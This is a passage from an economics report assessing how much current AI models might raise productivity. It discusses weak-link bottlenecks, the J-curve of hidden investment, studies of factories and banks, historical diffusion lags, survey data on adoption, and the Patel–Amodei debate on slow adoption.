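Charles Jones, who co-wrote the September paper, calls such tasks weak links. Output depends most on the essential tasks that improve least. In an earlier paper, he and two co-authors wrote that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that Jones sees weak links as a reason AI may not accelerate growth as much as people expect.

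Weak links also reduce the return to better models. With fixed proportions, the programmer in the example spends only 6% of the time on code, so doubling the coding speed from five to ten times the original adds only about 3% to output. With an elasticity of one, the same doubling adds 17%. If weak-link effects are strong, AI that keeps getting better at the same tasks won't do much more for the economy until it can also take on other tasks.

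Nobody knows how strong these bottlenecks are. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 for the whole economy, but they report that published estimates range from below one to above one. Those estimates mostly describe how firms have replaced one kind of worker or machine with another, so they may be a poor guide to jobs that firms have redesigned around AI.

In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, the value of a product depends on the quality of each step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin all the others. The model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a payment is correct only if the clerk has matched the invoice, chosen the right account and checked the bank details, and each step goes right 95% of the time. About 86% of payments are then correct. If AI makes the matching perfect, the share rises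 to 90%. But if the office also relaxes its check on bank details, and that step goes right only 80% of the time, the share falls to 76%, so the office works faster but makes more wrong payments than it did before using AI.

The same model suggests that human work may become more valuable, because doing the steps left to people well is worth more when the other steps are done better. Anthropic cites an argument by the economists Gans and Goldfarb that partial automation can raise workers' income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable, at least until AI can do the whole job.

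### What lies outside the formula

Critics of these estimates object that savings on old tasks aren't the most important effects of a new technology. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaving out the most important ones.

Hulten's theorem, for example, leaves out new uses. It weights a task by what people spent on it before, so it gives no weight to work that was too expensive to do at all. Suppose a small builder pays a lawyer $300 to review one contract a year, and AI cuts the price to $60. The formula counts the $240 saved. But if the builder now has three more contracts reviewed at $60 each, and each review is worth $180 to him, he gains another $360. New uses can therefore be worth more in total than the original saving, even though each is worth less than the old price, since the builder wasn't willing to pay that price for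 it.

Cheaper research could matter more, because new ideas raise productivity across the economy. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that productivity growth could double with even a fairly mild change, such as fields relying more on computing power for their discoveries.

Korinek and his co-authors find a much smaller effect. In their model, research gets a fixed share of GDP at any given date, so if AI raises GDP by 5%, it also raises research spending by 5%. That lifts TFP growth from 1.00% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in their most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger by 2030 than without AI.

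This result follows mainly from the assumption that AI helps research no more than it helps everything else. If AI instead doubled the effective amount of research in every field, the same equation would give a stock of ideas about 12% larger after ten years, which is as much as Anthropic's whole estimate for chat after allowing for failures. A 20% increase in research would give less than 3%. AI may have roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, but that is research done on computers. A trial of a new drug still has to wait for patients to get better. So the research effect is probably well below 12% over a decade with today's models, though it could be much larger than the paper suggests. Korinek's team call their own figure a likely lower bound, and more than one of the economists who reviewed the work thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress,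 according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

*Bridging Distant Ideas* describes an economic model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over new tasks fast enough. If AI models stopped improving, that process would end once firms had automated everything the existing models could do.

The third omission is reorganised production, which Anthropic names as a limit of its own estimate. Its economists point out that electricity and computers brought their largest gains when firms reorganised production, and they don't try to predict how firms will do so with AI. Reorganisation can also remove a weak link altogether, as a fixed electronic invoice format would for the wholesaler. But the estimates leave out what firms spend on connecting systems, training staff and redesigning jobs, which would offset some of the gains.

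### The estimates on the ladder

The table compares the estimates with the thresholds from the start of the report, again assuming that output would otherwise grow 2% a year. The first row converts Acemoglu's ten-year gain in GDP to a yearly figure, and the other rows show gains in labour productivity.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Output after ten years | Compared with earlier technologies |
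|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, published version | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 1 to 2% higher | Below electrification |
| Anthropic's November 2025 method, with the smaller savings assumed for mid-2026 | 0.3 to 0.5 points | 3 to 5% higher | About equal to electrification |
| Anthropic, with failures and bottlenecks | 0.6 to 0.8 points | 6 to 8% higher | Between electrification and the computer boom |
| Anthropic, with failures | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 10 to 12% higher | Slightly below the computer boom |
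| Anthropic, original | 1.8 points | 19% higher | Above the computer boom |

The two middle rows for Anthropic are the most useful starting point, because firms can't avoid failures and most jobs contain tasks that AI doesn't speed up. In those rows, the effect of using late-2025 models throughout the American economy falls between the effects of electrification and the computer boom. The models of December 2026 fail less often, and new uses and reorganisation would add to the total, so a gain as large as the computer boom's is plausible. The gain could still be smaller, because the time saved per task may be much less than Claude estimated.

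Anthropic's original estimate of 1.1 extra percentage points of TFP growth a year falls short of the higher thresholds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues require at least 1.6 points, and growth of 20 to 30% a year is far beyond either figure. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where models keep improving and do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches only about 15%.

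## The productivity J-curve

Even if AI saves as much time as these estimates assume, official productivity figures may not show the gain for years. A firm has to pay for reorganisation before it benefits, and statisticians record most of that spending but little of what the firm builds with it. Some technologies, such as electricity, are used by most industries but need further inventions and reorganisation to deliver their benefits. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that in the early years of such a *general-purpose technology*, measured productivity falls below its true level, and that it later rises above it. On a graph, the gap between measured and true productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

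People who think limited deployment is holding AI back can use the J-curve to explain why capable models have had little measured effect so far. But productivity would also dip if firms were spending money on a technology that never paid off.

### Ten people out of a hundred

Suppose the wholesaler has 100 employees, who produce 100 units of output a year. For two years, it assigns ten of them to redesign its processes. They connect a model to the accounting system, agree on an invoice format with suppliers and retrain the office staff. The other 90 keep working as before, so output falls to 90 units a year. The payroll hasn't changed, so measured productivity falls by 10%.

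The ten are building an intangible asset, a better way of working. If statisticians counted it at cost, as they would count a new warehouse, output would still be 100 and productivity would not have fallen.

After two years the ten return to their ordinary work, and the same 100 people now produce 110 units. Measured productivity is 22% above its low point. Part of that rise is a return on the redesign, which reduced output by 20 units in total. If an asset of that size must earn 5 units a year to cover its wear and the cost of capital, true productivity is only about 5% higher than at the start (110 ÷ 105).

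| Stage | Measured output | Measured productivity | Productivity with the asset counted | Measured productivity if the redesign fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Afterwards | 110 | 110 | 105 | 100 |

Customers do receive the extra ten units at the end. The figures exaggerate only how much more efficient the firm has become. In the last column, the redesign produces nothing useful and the ten workers go back to their old jobs. This failed firm has the same output figures as the successful one for the first two years.

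### When the error changes sign

The usual way to calculate TFP growth is to subtract the contributions of capital and labour from the growth in output:

gA = gY − (rK/Y) × gK − (wN/Y) × gN

Here Y is the value of output, K is capital, N is labour, r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, and w is the wage. The brackets therefore hold capital's and labour's shares of output. Each g is a growth rate, and gA is TFP growth, the remainder of output growth.

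This remainder is wrong if firms are producing assets that Y omits, or using assets that K omits. An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), gives the error as:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (gI − gK)

- I is the amount of measured investment in one type of capital, such as AI software, and z is its price per unit.
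- zI/Y is the share of measured output that firms spend on it.
- λ is what one unit is worth to a firm once it is installed and working, including the training and redesign that go with it.
- λ/z − 1 is therefore the hidden value that accompanies each dollar of measured investment.
- gI is the growth rate of this investment, and gK is the growth rate of the stock that firms have already installed.
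- Σ means adding up the results for all types of capital.

As long as λ is greater than z, the sign of the error depends on the last bracket. Official figures understate productivity growth while investment grows faster than the installed stock, and overstate it once investment grows more slowly than the stock. In the long run the two growth rates become equal and the error disappears, even if firms keep spending heavily on intangible assets.

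For example, suppose each dollar of AI investment comes with two dollars of hidden investment, AI investment makes up 1% of output, and it is growing by 40% a year while the installed stock grows by 15%. Official figures then understate TFP growth by half a percentage point (2 × 0.01 × 0.25). Some years later, AI investment might be 3% of output and growing by only 5%, with the stock still growing by 15%. The figures would then overstate TFP growth by 0.6 points, even though AI investment was still rising.

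The model assumes that hidden investments are, on average, worth what they cost. That is reasonable for correcting the accounts, but it means the model can't show whether firms' spending on AI will pay off.

### An estimate about computers, not AI

Since λ doesn't appear in any company's accounts, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock-market values. If one firm has $1 million more in software than a similar firm and is worth $3 million more, they treat the remaining $2 million as the value of the training and redesign that came with the software.

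Using this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. That entire correction is for intangible assets linked to computer hardware and software. It includes no separate estimate for AI, which was a small part of software spending at the time. If the gap had built up evenly since 1961, when their data on firms begin, it would have grown by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

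The size of such a correction depends heavily on how researchers interpret market values. In the 2018 version, each dollar of research and development capital was associated with $2.89 of market value in the simplest comparison, but only $1.85 in one that tracked the same firms over time and accounted for their marketing and administrative spending. The hidden part, meaning the value beyond the dollar itself, therefore fell from $1.89 to $0.85. This difference barely changes the correction for research spending, which grows at about the same rate as its stock, but similar uncertainty about software could more than halve the correction.

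The 2018 version also includes a rough calculation for AI. American GDP grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly from 2010 to 2017 than from 2000 to 2007, and 0.55% of 2017 GDP was $107 billion. Companies' measured investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so each dollar of it would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to account for the missing output. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors thought this was possible, because earlier research had found that a dollar of computer capital could be associated with nearly $12 of market value, with a margin of error of about $8 either way.

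However, $107 billion of hidden investment can explain only one year's shortfall. If it stayed at that level, measured output would be lower than true output but would grow at almost the same rate. To hold measured growth down every year, hidden investment would have to rise by about $107 billion a year, reaching roughly $750 billion after seven years. They accept that AI investment before 2017 was probably too small to explain much of the slowdown.

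### How much growth the dip could hide today

The same reasoning limits how much a J-curve can explain now. Suppose AI is adding a percentage point a year to productivity growth but official figures show none of it. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, hidden investment would have to rise by $300 billion each year. At $100,000 per worker, that is equivalent to three million more people working full time each year. After five years, nearly a tenth of the workforce would be redesigning work full time, about the same share as the ten people in a hundred at the wholesaler. Spending on data centres doesn't count towards this total, because statisticians already record it as investment.

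Hiding 0.3 points a year would take about 900,000 more people each year. That is easier to believe, especially if the work is spread across many employees who each spend a few hours a week on it.

Surveys suggest that the effort is far below the larger figure. At most American firms, adopting AI has mainly meant buying subscriptions, and only a quarter of British organisations have changed how they work to make the most of it. This weakens the J-curve as an explanation for AI's small measured effect. Firms that have barely begun to reorganise have little hidden investment, so the dip can't be hiding a large gain. They may still gain later, but the main reason for the delay would be that they had yet to reorganise.

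### American factories

For a long time, the evidence for J-curves came mostly from national figures and stock markets. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in individual businesses, using US Census Bureau surveys of about 28,500 factories and 55,000 manufacturing firms. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote this paper. The study covers AI from before ChatGPT, such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will break down. About 23% of factories used any such AI in 2021.

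Here too, well-run businesses are more likely to adopt AI, which can hide a loss from adopting it. In a simple comparison, factories that used more AI produced more. McElheran and colleagues tried three ways of removing this bias. Each result below shows the effect of raising AI use by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much factories differ.

| Comparison | How it deals with firms' choice to adopt | Effect on productivity |
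|---|---|---|
| Factories with more and less AI in 2021 | Adjusts for size, industry, equipment, management, workers' education and other technology | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Removes lasting differences between firms | About 2% lower |
| Factories where a lack of AI expertise was or wasn't an obstacle | Uses only the difference in AI use linked to expertise | 44% lower |

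The 44% figure needs the most explanation. In the survey, some plant managers said a lack of expertise stopped them from using AI. McElheran and her co-authors argue that AI expertise affects whether a factory adopts AI but shouldn't otherwise affect how well it makes things. As a check, they looked at workshops that make small custom orders and at firms with a single factory. Expertise made no clear difference to AI use in either group, so their argument predicts that it should make no clear difference to output either, and it didn't.

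But factories without this obstacle used only about a twelfth of a standard deviation more AI than the others. The method therefore multiplies the small productivity difference between the two groups by about twelve, including any part of it that AI didn't cause. The result also applies only to the roughly 3% of factories whose decision to use AI depended on expertise, and these were much less likely than average to have digitised their information. The estimate has also changed between drafts. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports a loss of around 60 percentage points, taken from an earlier draft. A loss of 1 to 2% is a better guide for a typical factory.

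Some of the loss was real rather than a gap in the statistics. Factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods and bought more robots, which suggests that production became harder to coordinate while they rebuilt it. Older factories also dropped useful management habits, such as showing production targets to ordinary workers and reviewing results with them. By the study's estimate, the loss of these habits explains about half of the productivity loss at factories more than 25 years old. The wholesaler would suffer a similar loss if it stopped asking the clerk about odd invoices because a model now handled them. A firm that destroys know-how isn't building a hidden asset, so it may not recover the lost output.

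The study also found signs of recovery. Between 2017 and 2021, firms that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster than other firms. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker over the four years. The extra employment growth came while manufacturing employment as a whole was shrinking.

The later gain of 0.3% makes up less than a fifth of the earlier loss of nearly 2%, although the two figures measure productivity in slightly different ways. So the typical adopter was recovering by 2021 but may still have been less productive than it would have been without AI. The growth figures also include only firms that survived, so they overstate the gains if AI pushed some firms out of business. McElheran's team say the later gains are less certain than the early losses.

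AI's effect varied greatly with a firm's age. The estimates imply that in the first period, up to 2017, AI raised productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it by about 2% at 25-year-old firms and 4% at 50-year-old ones. In the second period, the extra growth in revenue per worker was about 2% for a new firm, 0.8% for a ten-year-old one and 0.3% for a 25-year-old one. Young firms have fewer old routines to disrupt. The age pattern fits the startup experiment in which firms that learned to redesign their work completed 12% more tasks within weeks, with no sign of a dip.

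Firms trying to enter new markets or launch new products also lost less than others, perhaps because they could spread the fixed cost of AI over rising sales. Firms that competed mainly on low costs had no such advantage. A firm that uses AI only to produce the same goods with fewer people may therefore face a deeper dip than one that is expanding.

The dip might be smaller for language models than for factory AI. An office can try a chatbot without stopping a production line and cancel the subscription if it doesn't help. But redesigning a whole process around an agent is closer to what the factories did.

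### American banks

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) looked for a similar dip after banks adopted generative AI. The study covers 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and counts a bank as an adopter once it mentions generative AI in its regulatory filings. Adoption lowered return on equity, which is yearly profit as a percentage of shareholders' money, by 4.28 percentage points. The fall was 5.17 points at the smallest three-quarters of banks and 1.29 points at the largest quarter.

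Adopting banks performed better than others to begin with, so a simple comparison would mislead here too. Kikuchi instead builds a comparison group from banks that hadn't adopted, weighted so that the group's earlier profits moved like those of the adopters. Any gap that opens after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 counts as the effect of AI. This method accounts for differences that already existed, but not for later events that affected adopters more. For instance, interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and some banks coped much better than others.

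The size of the effect is hard to believe. Kikuchi also reports a fall in yearly profit equal to 0.46% of a bank's assets. For a bank with $1 billion in assets, that is $4.6 million a year, a lot for a small bank to spend on generative AI. Some of the adopters may have done little more than mention it in a filing, and a mention can be a warning about risk or a promise to investors.

Kikuchi interprets the fall as the early part of a J-curve, in which strong banks accept lower profits while they invest in equipment and specialists. But the paper's theory predicted that large banks would be hurt more, because they have more old systems to connect, and the results showed the opposite. Profit also differs from productivity. A bank that hires twenty AI specialists earns less that year whether or not they ever build anything useful.

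### Telling delay from failure

Records of what firms spend on redesign would be the most direct evidence. Most companies could at least estimate the hours their staff spend on training, connecting systems and changing procedures. If the J-curve explains the missing gains, firms that spend more of these hours should appear less productive than similar firms at first and more productive a few years later. If firms that only bought subscriptions show equally small gains, hidden investment can't explain their results.

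Another test is whether firms that began reorganising in 2024 recover before those that began in 2026, as they should if the payoff is only delayed. Researchers would have to include firms that closed or gave up on AI, which the growth figures for manufacturers leave out. They would also have to compare early and late starters on the same date, when both have access to the same models. Otherwise, gains from a better model could be mistaken for gains from reorganising.

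Market values could show sooner whether redesign creates valuable assets, because investors can price those assets before they raise output. If it does, a firm that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its processes should be worth more than a similar firm with the same buildings, machines and software. The relevant firms are those that use AI, such as wholesalers and insurers, since the share prices of AI developers depend mostly on their own expected sales. Even then, a high price during a boom may reflect only hope. The evidence would be more convincing if the difference in value survived a fall in AI shares, or if higher profits followed.

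Even a real recovery could come from newer models a firm adopted along the way. The wholesaler could check by running its original model in the new process on a month of past invoices and counting the mistakes.

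## How long earlier technologies took to pay off, and how fast AI is spreading

Electric motors were driving factory machines by about 1883, but electricity did little for American productivity growth until the 1920s. Economists call the time between a technology becoming available and its widespread productive use a *diffusion lag*. If AI's lag is as long, today's models could be able to do much of the work in an office and still change the economy little for decades.

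### How factories took up electricity

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. A History News Network article about the paper describes factories with many floors stacked around the engine and all the belts running at the same speed. Owners had to put each machine where the shaft could reach it, even if that meant moving materials up and down the building.

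Warren Devine's *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the change to electricity into three stages:

1. A large electric motor replaced the steam engine and turned the same long shaft.
2. Owners divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor ("group drive").
3. Each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared ("unit drive").

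Electric drive used slightly less energy and sometimes cost less to run. The larger gain came from reorganising the factory, because wires could carry power to places that shafts couldn't reach. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and stop one machine for repairs while the others kept running.

In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The share did not reach half until the 1920s, and *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) puts it at 80% by 1930.

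David's main explanation, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that replacing steam or water-powered factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose a steam factory costs $80,000 a year to run. An electric one would cost $90,000 a year, with $65,000 for running it and $25,000 to pay off the building and motors. The owner of the steam factory should keep it. But a newcomer has to pay for a building either way. If a new steam factory also took $25,000 a year to pay off, it would cost $105,000 a year in total, so the newcomer should choose electricity.

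The best electric factories therefore appeared first in fast-growing industries, such as tobacco, metal products and transport equipment, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper. Elsewhere, many firms attached motors to their old shafts and left the engines idle. These firms then had more capital for the same output, which lowered their measured productivity.

For a long time, researchers had trouble testing this account on individual factories because the original census records no longer existed.

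### Steam, computers and a dispute about the delay

Steam took even longer to pay off. The historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine (cited in IMF 2025). One reason is that the industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy, so even large gains there added little to national output.

IBM released its first personal computer in 1981. In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 15 years after IBM's release. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a Goldman Sachs economist also puts the delay at 15 years.

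Economists disagree about how much of that delay needs explaining. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 1994 that computers were still too small a share of firms' capital to add much to growth, which resembles Crafts's point about steam. David put more weight on old factories and the need to redesign them. If small scale causes the delay, the gains from AI should grow roughly in line with its use, but if redesign causes it, most offices could be using AI every day and still gain little.

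### What holds people and firms back

Old equipment is a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for electricity, since office workers can open a chatbot on the computers they already have. But firms still lack many of the things they need alongside a model, such as reliable products, searchable records and procedures that suit an agent.

People also need to learn how to use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they used AI for. People with more experience of AI used it for more tasks. Workers who did a task where AI use is common were also more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and his co-authors suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tool on an obvious use and then apply it elsewhere. Some of the pattern may reflect enthusiasm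 for new tools, but if their explanation is right, people will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience.

Rules and liability cause a different kind of delay. Clerical and administrative workers, such as the wholesaler's accounts clerk, use AI less than exposure scores predict. Bick's team think limited technical skills, compliance rules and data privacy may be the reasons. People with a lot of autonomy at work often use AI more than the scores predict, perhaps because they don't need permission.

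### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the fullest argument that AI faces the same limits. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In a conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said the last stage takes the longest. It often needs many people to agree, and a better model may not help with that. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can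 see the drawbacks.

They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, so those parts weren't holding the job back. Gains can also cancel out in competitive fields such as law, where neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both use AI to write longer filings.

Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after it added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so users no longer had to pick one from a menu. OpenAI removed that barrier with one product release, but other barriers, such as the habits of a wholesaler's suppliers, can't be removed that way.

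Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test in the short run. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because it concerns how slowly society adapts. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. This criticism is fair because a slow first few years would fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

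### How many workers use AI

The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) measures each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI reached almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 in about two years. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share, and PCs took about twelve.

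That comparison favors AI, because the 40% includes people who used it only at home. Just 28% of workers had used it for their jobs. At work, generative AI is spreading about as fast as PCs did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*. PCs were also expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, so early use of AI is weaker evidence that people find it valuable.

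The share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% in late 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Among managers it reached 72%. In early 2026, half of employees told Gallup they used AI at least a few times a year, as WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) notes that another recent survey found a decline.

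### Why the figures for firms are lower

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20% said they used it (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). TechInformed puts the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter. By August, use ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest (Poleg, *AI adoption by firm size*, 2026).

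Older Census figures were much lower, partly because the survey asked a narrower question. Until late 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it only for marketing or bookkeeping could truthfully answer no. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) concludes that the gap between high AI use among workers and low use among firms was mostly an illusion.

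Even the new question may miss some use. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. Applying that ratio to American data from early 2025 gives an estimate of 34% of firms, twice the figure from the new question. The European survey lists eight technologies, which probably reminds firms of uses they would otherwise leave out. But firms that remember using AI only when they see a list probably don't rely on it much.

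The figure was far higher in a November 2025 survey of executives, which found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Firm size can explain less than half of the gap. Allen, writing for the Federal Reserve, attributes much of it to size because fewer than 1% of American firms have 250 or more employees but those firms employ 56% of workers. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the share rose only from 18% to 32%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the wording of the questions, who answered them, and pressure on executives to appear up to date.

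### From access to reorganised work

Adoption figures measure very different things, and the share falls quickly as the measure becomes more demanding.

| What the survey measures | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 |
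| Workers who use AI at work every day | 13% | First quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours in which generative AI helps | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Firms where AI does more than help with existing tasks | At most 6% | Winter 2025–26 |

The first row comes closest to measuring access, and Allen treats it as an upper limit on how many people have AI tools at work. The figures for past-week use and work hours come from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Together they imply that someone who uses AI in a given week uses it for about a sixth of their working time, or six to seven hours of a 40-hour week.

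The last row is a rough calculation from the Census survey. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped staff with tasks they already did, so at most a third of the 18% of firms that used AI had it replace tasks or create new ones. Most firms that replaced tasks with AI replaced only a few. More than half of the firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions. Even the firms in the last row may not have redesigned a whole process.

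In Gallup's survey, 27% of employees at firms using AI reported large disruption to their workplace over the past year, compared with 12% at other firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Disruption can mean redundancies or a new manager as well as redesigned work, so these figures don't show how many firms have reorganised around AI.

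### How far the comparison with electricity holds

The figures for electricity measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, so the closest equivalent for AI is its share of work hours (6.3%) rather than the share of workers who use it (45%). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power after about 17 years. AI passed 5% of work hours in three and a half years, so on this rough comparison it has spread about five times as fast. Cheap access over existing networks probably explains much of the difference.

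Reorganisation may not speed up as much. Factories first used electricity by connecting a new motor to the old drive shaft, and a clerk who asks a chatbot to read a PDF is using AI in a similar way. Factories later gave each machine its own motor. The equivalent for the wholesaler is an electronic invoice that goes straight from the supplier to an AI agent. The wholesaler doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out, but it does have to persuade its suppliers, connect its old accounting system and decide who pays for mistakes. New firms can skip much of this, as new factories did, so they may show the gains first.

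If AI took as long to pay off as computers did, counting from ChatGPT's release, its gains would become obvious around 2037. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects five to eight years instead, because each new technology spreads faster than the last. But he runs an AI company, and faster adoption doesn't guarantee faster reorganisation. A lag somewhat shorter than the computer's seems the most reasonable guess, but there are few precedents to base it on.

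These earlier technologies also kept improving while firms adapted to them, which the freeze assumption rules out for AI. A firm with PCs in 1981 could not have sold online however it reorganised, because there was no commercial internet. Part of the 15-year wait was therefore for better technology. Firms using a frozen AI model might need less time to adapt, because the model would stop changing, but they would also miss the kind of improvements that helped earlier technologies pay off.

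## Whether slow adoption shows that something is missing from the models

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that a model as able as an employee would spread the way new staff do, without a long delay. A firm that hires a good accounts clerk gets useful work within weeks, whereas owners had to rebuild their factories before electric motors paid off. Patel calls it "cope for missing capabilities" to explain AI's small economic effect outside coding by saying that technology takes time to spread.

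### The comparison with hiring

Firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow, good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, and a bad choice is expensive. Patel says a model equal to a human employee would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and shared files in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. A firm that had found one good AI worker could also start more copies without risking a bad hire. Patel argues that firms would therefore adopt such models faster than they hire people. They haven't done so, and Patel concludes that the models lack something.

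He quotes a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes says that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants find a place in a new economy immediately, and that AGI would be able to do whatever they do.

This is a good argument against the claim that today's models could take over most office jobs as they now exist, but a much weaker one against the claim that firms could get far more from the same models by changing the jobs. Electric motors could not do a factory worker's job, but they still raised output once owners had rearranged their factories around them.

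The comparison also makes hiring look simpler than it is. Firms, schools and courts have spent centuries making it easy to employ people. A new clerk arrives with references and a qualification, and the wholesaler already has a payroll, a standard contract and a manager who knows how to train clerks. If the clerk steals, the wholesaler can dismiss and sue them, and the state can prosecute. An AI agent has no reputation or savings to lose, so the wholesaler has to work out who would cover the loss from a wrong payment before it lets the agent make payments.

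Copying also has a drawback, because it can spread a flaw. A fake email about new bank details might fool only one clerk in a hundred, but a fraudster who fools one copy of a model can fool every other copy with the same weakness.

Skilled immigrants don't always find work quickly. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for a licence without being any less skilled. Most office jobs need no licence, so licensing can't explain a long delay in general, but the example shows that slow adoption isn't always a sign of missing ability.

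### "Extremely fast, but not instant"

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that AI's spread through the economy would be "extremely fast, but not instant". He said the delay was real and didn't come only from the models' limits.

His example was Claude Code, which a developer can set up easily. Individual developers and young startups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers have to approve the tool, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Leaders who don't follow AI closely have to understand why they should spend, say, $50 million on it. They then have to explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

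The startup and the food company can buy the same model on the same day, so differences in the model can't explain why they adopt it months apart. Amodei also said that large firms were buying Claude Code much faster than they had bought plain access to Anthropic's models, because Claude Code was a more compelling product. How much customers spend therefore depends partly on what developers build around a model. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in blaming slow sales on procurement, though he also described his customers as unusually quick.

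Patel and Amodei disagree less than their exchange suggests. When Patel said that some people think "we're basically at AGI" and only adoption is slow, Amodei answered that he didn't believe that. He expects a delay even after AI reaches the level of Nobel Prize winners. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

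Mowshowitz rejected Patel's position more firmly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). He said the main barrier to adoption of Claude Code was getting people to try it. He also asked what Patel would expect if developers stopped making new frontier models that day. If slow adoption were only an excuse, AI's usefulness should then stay roughly where it was. Mowshowitz predicted that firms would instead automate most of the tasks in today's white-collar digital work if they had ten years to adapt to existing systems.

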